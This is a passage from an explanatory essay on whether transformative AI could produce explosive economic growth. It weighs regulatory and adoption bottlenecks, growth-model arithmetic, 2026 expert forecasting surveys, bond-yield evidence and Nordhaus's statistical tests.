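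They doubt that such restrictions would hold for decades. AI could multiply output many times and give a country a military advantage, so they expect control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also mention the bans Britain used to try to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers still took machines and blueprints abroad and skilled workers still left, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

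Cheaper training would make enforcement harder. Besiroglu said in 2023 that the cost of training a given system was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 ten years later, and governments would have to watch far more people.

This is a good argument against relying on limits on training, but it's much weaker against limits on use. Someone who can train a powerful AI at home still needs planning permission for a power station and clinical trials for a drug. The British example has the same weakness, because the smuggled machines went to places where people were free to use them.

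In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, Arjun Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, emphasise limits on the use of AI. Housing, energy, transport and health care make up more than a third of US GDP and involve heavy regulation and complicated physical work. AI could even slow these sectors down. For example, someone who opposes a new building can use a chatbot to write a long objection in five minutes, which an official then has to answer.

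Suppose regulation holds a third of the economy to 3% annual growth while the rest grows by 30% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two parts is 0.5, total growth would be about 20% in the first year, 15% in the fourth and 7% in the tenth. Output would more than triple in a decade, but growth would never reach 30%. Strict rules in a few large industries could therefore prevent explosive growth even if AI development were not restricted.

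Clancy expects governments to update their rules eventually, but slowly, because democracies have to negotiate each change. Besiroglu answers that if AI made most human labour worthless, the owners of AI might gain enough political power to remove rules they disliked. He thinks this would be unfortunate, and he doesn't claim to know how regulation will turn out.

### Slow adoption

Firms and public services often ignore useful technology for decades. Ramani and Wang's examples include the London Underground, which still pays train drivers nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades. They also cite Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri's finding that differences in how intensively countries use new technologies explain much of the difference in their incomes.

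Besiroglu thinks AI would spread faster than earlier machines because an AI that could do everything a person does could take over a job without many other changes, whereas factory owners had to reorganise their plants around electric motors. Clancy objects that a robot might have to learn some jobs as slowly as a human apprentice, because useful data would arrive only as it worked. For many jobs this would delay only the first robot, since developers could copy what it learned to all the others. Copying would help less where knowledge is unwritten and specific to one workplace, which Ramani and Wang think is common.

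Their evidence about AI's technical limits has held up less well. They said OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 for some time might mean that making models bigger was becoming less worthwhile, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Their point that robots lag far behind language models matters more for growth, because so much work is physical.

Slow adoption could prevent explosive growth by spreading the gains over time. If output increased 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu expect at most 30 to 40 years between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation. Over 40 years, the same increase would average 26% a year.

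They add that growth may speed up late in the process of automation. Suppose firms automate 1% of today's tasks every year, machines do those tasks in unlimited amounts, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, growth starts at 2% a year and is only about 4% when half the tasks remain. It passes 30% when 8% remain, because each year's automation then removes a large share of the tasks that still limit output.

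That last stage would take more than 90 years to arrive, which is after 2100. If firms automated 2.5% of today's tasks each year, it would arrive in about 33 years. Both cases assume that firms automate a growing fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If they automate a constant fraction of them, as Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past, this late surge never happens.

### AI that is too unreliable to deploy

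Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend. If developers can't do this reliably, firms may keep people in charge of important decisions or not use the systems at all. An AI that invents facts can't replace a lawyer or a doctor if someone has to check everything it produces.

Erdil and Besiroglu treat requirements for human supervision as a limit on the share of tasks that AI can take over. If people had to keep 25% of tasks and the elasticity between tasks were about a third, automating the rest would raise output at most eightfold, even if every displaced worker moved to the remaining tasks. Growth could then average 30% a year for no more than eight years. If people had to keep just 5% of tasks, output could rise 89-fold, enough for 17 years of such growth. They think the 25% case could well prevent explosive growth, though they consider both the 25% share and the elasticity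 pessimistic.

Unreliable AI could hold back growth even without an international agreement to restrict it, because countries and companies have no reason to deploy systems that would harm them. Those that expect to gain from AI would be tempted to ignore a global ban. Visible failures could also frighten governments into imposing stricter rules.

### Would one willing country be enough?

Davidson argues that people would have huge incentives to remove any bottleneck, and that one country willing to do so would be enough. This is true in principle, but world growth could take a long time to rise if the country started small. If the country's economy grew by 40% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would pass 30% once the country produced about 73% of world output.

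| Country's share of world output at the start | Years until world growth passes 30% | Increase in the country's output by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 460-fold |
| 10% | 10 | 33-fold |
| 25% | 7 | 10-fold |

A small country would probably run out of land, energy and materials long before its output rose 460-fold, unless it could buy them abroad. Other governments could then slow its growth by restricting trade. A country as large as the United States or China would rely much less on imports, so the argument is strongest when one of the biggest economies allows rapid growth.

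The incentives are real, but they don't guarantee success. People have strong reasons to build more homes in expensive cities, but local residents and planning rules often stop them. Clancy adds that firms have had growing incentives to automate for a century and have spent much more on research, yet growth hasn't sped up.

Davidson also points to catch-up growth. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, and 30% is only about three times that. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), replies that China started from a much lower base. He writes that people can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. China's record shows that a large country can build homes, factories and roads very quickly, but China could copy existing technology. The difference between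 the growth rates also compounds. Ten years of 10% growth multiplies output 2.6 times, while ten years of 30% growth multiplies it almost 14 times.

His other comparisons are weaker. Companies often grow by more than 30% a year, but they can hire people and buy supplies from the rest of the economy. Bacteria can double in ten minutes under ideal conditions, with plenty of food and space. These examples show that complex systems can grow quickly and that people can manage fast-growing organisations, but not that an entire economy can expand all of its inputs at that speed.

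### Can the models be trusted this far from experience?

Hammond also doubts forecasts of explosive growth because, he argues, they assume that returns measured in today's economy would hold in one that looks completely different. A pizzeria may become more productive as it expands, but people eventually have enough pizza and spend their money on something else, so increasing returns in one business don't necessarily produce increasing returns in the whole economy. He also expects the returns to research to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough.

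If he is right about research, the argument that better technology would keep accelerating growth fails. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation about the number of AI workers would be unaffected, because it assumes no technological progress. Hammond objects to that calculation because people would have to want everything the AI workers produced, and even a rich person who owns many cars has only 24 hours a day to enjoy them.

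None of these sceptics shows that explosive growth is impossible. Ramani and Wang write in The Gradient that neither their essay nor the research on economic growth rules it out, though they expect AI to matter about as much as earlier great inventions. Clancy says he doesn't consider it "simply impossible". Hammond struggles to imagine 30% growth "on a sustained basis", but he expects AI to speed up growth for a while, perhaps dramatically, and thinks a larger speedup would end sooner. His view is compatible with a short burst of 30% growth.

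Clancy and Besiroglu disagree most deeply about how much intelligence can achieve. Besiroglu expects powerful AI to design better experiments, find substitutes for scarce materials and create so much wealth that governments change their rules. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that several of these solutions could fail together if AI is less useful than they expect. Clancy doubts that reasoning alone can predict how an economy would behave in conditions nobody has observed. For the same reason, he suspects that even superhuman reasoning might change the world more slowly than many people expect.

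## What forecasters, markets and economic data signal

Nobody can test growth models against an economy with transformative AI, because none has existed, but there is some evidence from outside the models. Economists and forecasters have published their expectations, long-term bond prices reflect what investors expect, and official statistics might show the first stages of an acceleration in growth. Most of this evidence covers the next 10 to 30 years, and very little reaches 2100.

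### A forecast for the whole century

In 2018 Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published a survey of experts on long-run growth. On average, the experts expected world output per head to grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If that uncertainty follows a normal distribution, growth has about a 95% chance of averaging between −0.1% and 4.3% a year.

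This is weaker evidence against explosive growth than it looks, because a surge late in the century has little effect on a 90-year average. If output per head grew by 2% a year until 2090 and then by 30% a year for a decade, the average would be only 4.8%. Under the normal curve, the chance of an average at least that high is just under 1%. With only one year of 30% growth, the average would be 2.3%, well within the range the experts thought likely.

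Even the 1% depends on assuming a normal curve, which makes extreme outcomes very rare. The experts also specialised in growth, not AI, and they answered years before ChatGPT. Their forecast shows what growth economists expected in the 2010s, but it is a poor guide to the probability of transformative AI, because most of them had little reason to consider it.

### What economists expected in 2026

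*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is a much more detailed survey that asks directly about powerful AI. It collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents an average of eight hours.

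Respondents first gave the probability of three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as quickly as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

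On average, economists gave slow AI progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%.

Respondents then forecast US economic growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The table gives the median forecasts for average annual growth in 2045–2049. The last column shows the range from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

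| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Range if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group's forecast came close to 30%, even for a world in which AI had surpassed people at most tasks about 15 years earlier. With rapid AI progress, economists expected the US economy to be about 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of the drop.

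The economists' written explanations match the arguments for weak links and slow adoption. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations, and trade wars. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10% because none ever has.

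These lags would have to be long. Karger and colleagues told respondents to count a capability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. If AI reached that point in 2030 and hardware prices kept halving every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu expected, the computing power for each AI worker would cost about a hundredth as much by 2047. In the simplest model of a fully automated economy, workers that cheap would push growth far above 30%. An economist who forecasts 3.5% must therefore expect that people will still do many essential tasks in the late 2040s, or that firms will take decades to adopt machines far cheaper than their staff. Either is possible, and the scenario covers most but not all tasks.

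The survey has some weaknesses as a guide to expert opinion. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting the answers made little difference. The researchers also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently.

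The scenarios describe 2030, and the forecasts stop at 2050. Someone who expects extremely capable AI in 2045 would have chosen the slow scenario and might still expect explosive growth in the 2060s.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts. For growth in 2045–2049, about 80% of the variation came from individual economists' uncertainty, since each gave a range instead of a single number. Another 19% came from disagreement about growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress was.

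On these figures, disagreement about economic effects matters about 65 times as much as disagreement about AI. But the method makes disagreement about AI look small. Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so if two economists disagree about which of those is more likely, that counts as disagreement about economics. The researchers also acknowledge that two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine quite different AI systems.

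The result also depends on the sample. A typical economist in the survey thinks rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability from 7% to 20% adds only about 0.1 points to the overall forecast. For someone who thinks such AI would bring growth of 30%, the same change would add more than 3 points. The finding is convincing for economists who expect modest effects from any kind of AI, but it doesn't show that the probability of powerful AI is unimportant to the wider dispute.

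### When forecasters expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of experts who forecast AI progress over several years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

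Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and another 40% chance between 2050 and 2100. If the experts are right, half of the probability of AGI this century falls after the period that Karger and colleagues asked about.

The definition leaves out physical work, so AGI in this sense could exist while people still did most building, nursing and repairs. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that free cognitive work alone would raise output by about a fifth. The panel's dates are therefore evidence that AI able to do all office work is likely this century, but not that growth will reach 20 or 30% a year.

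### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If most investors expected explosive growth, lenders would demand a higher return for giving up money now, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that expecting AI to kill everyone would also raise real rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see.

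The Ramsey rule, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, gives the size of the effect:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × g

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per head, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

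The yield on a 30-year bond reflects average expected growth over the bond's whole life. If investors were certain that growth would be 2% for 20 years and then 30% for 10, growth would average 11.3% and the bond would yield 12.3%.

Chow and colleagues found some support for this link in past data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The data points overlap, so they carry less information than the same number of independent ones would. The researchers found a similar link using long-term inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

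Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument in a January 2023 forum post. They noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Their examples include a 50-year inflation-linked bond that Britain sold in autumn 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%. Its buyers agreed to lose about 70% of their investment's purchasing power by 2071. Anyone who expected to be dead or far richer by then would have had little reason to accept that loss.

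### How much a bond yield can reveal

Low yields are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth within 30 years, but they can't show that investors rule it out. A bond's price depends on how much investors would value its payment in each possible future, weighted by how likely that future is. In an explosive future, investors would be so rich that the payment would be worth almost nothing to them. A 10% chance of that future therefore lowers the price of a 30-year bond by about 10%, which raises its annual yield by only about a third of a percentage point.

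The table uses the same assumptions as before. Growth is 2% for all 30 years, or 2% for 20 years and 30% for the last ten.

| Chance that investors give to explosive growth | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

Yields often move by more than this for ordinary reasons. Chow and colleagues report that the US ten-year real yield rose from below −1% in March 2022 to 1.6% by the time of their post. That rise is larger than the one the table gives for a 50% chance of explosive growth, and most of it came before ChatGPT's release, as central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation. The US government's 30-year inflation-linked bonds yielded roughly 2.5% in 2025, much more than in 2021 but still below the 3% that the rule gives for ordinary growth with these values of ρ and γ.

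Investors don't seem to share the most aggressive forecasts. In a March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the rule itself, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can mean more of the same goods, which people soon value less, or new goods, which they may want a great deal. Someone in 1900 who knew that antibiotics were coming might have saved more to afford them. If AI brings many new goods, growth could be fast without a large rise in interest rates.

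Another objection is that the people who buy safe bonds may not be the ones who gain from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, who modelled different kinds of investors. In his main results, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, and the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. If AI enriches the owners of risky assets and threatens everyone else's wages, workers may save more, which pushes safe rates down.

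### Bond yields when AI companies release new models

Researchers can also look at how bond prices change when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth.

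Bond yields fell rather than rose around the release of new AI models. At some maturities the average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days beforehand, possibly because outside experts often get early access.

Many other things affect bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real dates with 5,000 sets of random dates. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, falls this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.039 after adjusting for the number of bonds tested). With 30 days on each side, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.132).

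They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases, and was statistically significant there in both windows. They still found a fall after leaving out any one, two or three dates, although it was no longer statistically significant in some of the smaller samples.

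In a simple model based on the same theory as the Ramsey rule, these falls mean that investors came to expect slower growth, a lower risk of extinction, or a lower chance of a world so rich that money stops mattering. If growth expectations explain the falls entirely, each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or nearly 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that this effect is surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

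They consider other explanations that are compatible with faster growth, including Maresca's. Another is that AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of the gain and buy safe assets. A third is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

The study is reasonable evidence that investors think AI could affect the whole economy, because government bonds reacted, not just technology shares. But if good news about AI can lower yields, low yields don't necessarily mean investors expect slow growth. That weakens Chow and colleagues' argument, though it doesn't show that investors expect explosive growth.

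Even a perfect reading of the bond market would cover only part of the century. A 30-year bond sold in 2026 matures in 2056, so its price would hardly change if investors became certain that growth would accelerate sharply in 2080.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

Economic statistics could give some warning if growth builds up gradually. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus worked out what should happen before a growth explosion driven by information technology, then looked for it in US data. In his model, computers and software become cheaper and increasingly replace labour, so capital becomes steadily more important.

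| Expected sign of an approaching explosion | Found in the data? |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Wages grow faster and faster | No |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | No |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Spending shifts towards goods that are quickly getting cheaper | No |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, slowly |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly |

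Nordhaus concluded that an explosion was not near. Even the two positive trends, extended forward, pointed to a date around 2100.

The five negative results are good evidence against an explosion that was already building when he wrote. They are weaker evidence against one that begins later in the century, because his data end before ChatGPT and he assumes that information technology replaces labour gradually. If AI becomes able to do most jobs within a decade, the statistics might show nothing unusual until that decade begins. Growth figures also give little warning in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulations.

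The date of 2100 also deserves little weight as a forecast, because it comes from extending two slow trends over about 80 years, and nobody knows whether AI will follow them.

### The latest figures

Karger and colleagues gave their survey respondents figures that roughly update two of the tests. In the most recent five-year period, total factor productivity in the United States grew by 0.97% a year and output per hour by 1.94%. Neither shows an acceleration. Output per hour grew faster between 1947 and 2007, at 2.3% a year. The economists in the survey expected total factor productivity growth to reach only 1.2% by 2030, a smaller rise than in the computer boom of the late 1990s.

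Workers received 55.5% of US income in 2025. Economists expected their share to fall to 50% by 2050, or to 45% if AI progress is rapid. If it kept falling at the slower rate, workers would still receive about 39% in 2100, whereas in most models of explosive growth their share falls towards zero.

Possible early signs of AI's effects have appeared in the job market, but they are disputed. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused part of the decline.

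Investment is the only figure that has changed dramatically. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Karger and colleagues, estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about $448 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025. That equals about 1.5% of US output. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the same companies, excluding Oracle, planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. Not all of this money goes to AI or stays in the United States.

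High investment shows that these companies expect AI to earn a great deal, but not necessarily that they expect it to transform growth. A company could recover its spending by taking business from competitors or by replacing staff at slightly lower cost. Still, Andrews and Farboodi mention a 2026 paper by Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter, who argue that investment on this scale, combined with the industry's own forecasts, implies high expected growth with great uncertainty. Investors in data centres therefore appear more optimistic than bond investors, if low yields are interpreted in the usual way.

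### Why GDP may miss part of the change

Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. When a product becomes very cheap, people may buy much more of it and still spend less on it in total, so its weight falls. Jones's figures for computers' share of income already show this pattern.

Suppose AI services start at 3% of spending, their price halves every year, and people buy 41% more of them each year, so spending on them falls by about 29% a year. Also suppose everything else grows by 2% a year at constant prices. The table compares the usual method with one that keeps the first year's prices throughout.

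| Year | Growth with up-to-date weights | Growth at first-year prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 16.6% |

By the tenth year, people use 32 times as many AI services as at the start. Economic growth is 2% when measured by the usual method, but close to the rate that defines transformative AI when measured at first-year prices.

It makes sense that the usual method of measuring growth gives AI services less weight. If people already have so many that they would pay almost nothing for more, doubling the supply again benefits them little. Measuring growth at first-year prices leaves this out and exaggerates the gain. Much of the low measured growth is therefore real, and it comes from the same effect that makes weak links important.

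GDP leaves out benefits that people don't pay for. A free AI tutor or doctor could greatly improve someone's life while adding almost nothing to GDP, or even lowering it by replacing a paid service. GDP also understates the benefit of new products, because price indexes usually miss most of a new product's value when it first appears.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some of the 2026 survey respondents who expected the fastest growth doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure in a radically changed world. They asked, for example, whether economic activity in outer space would count.

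These problems could lead to Korinek's scenario, in which AI is very capable but measured growth is low. The world could therefore look unlike today's even if growth in the late 2040s matches the forecasts of 2.5 to 5.3%. Those forecasts are still evidence against transformative AI under the growth definition, at least by 2050.
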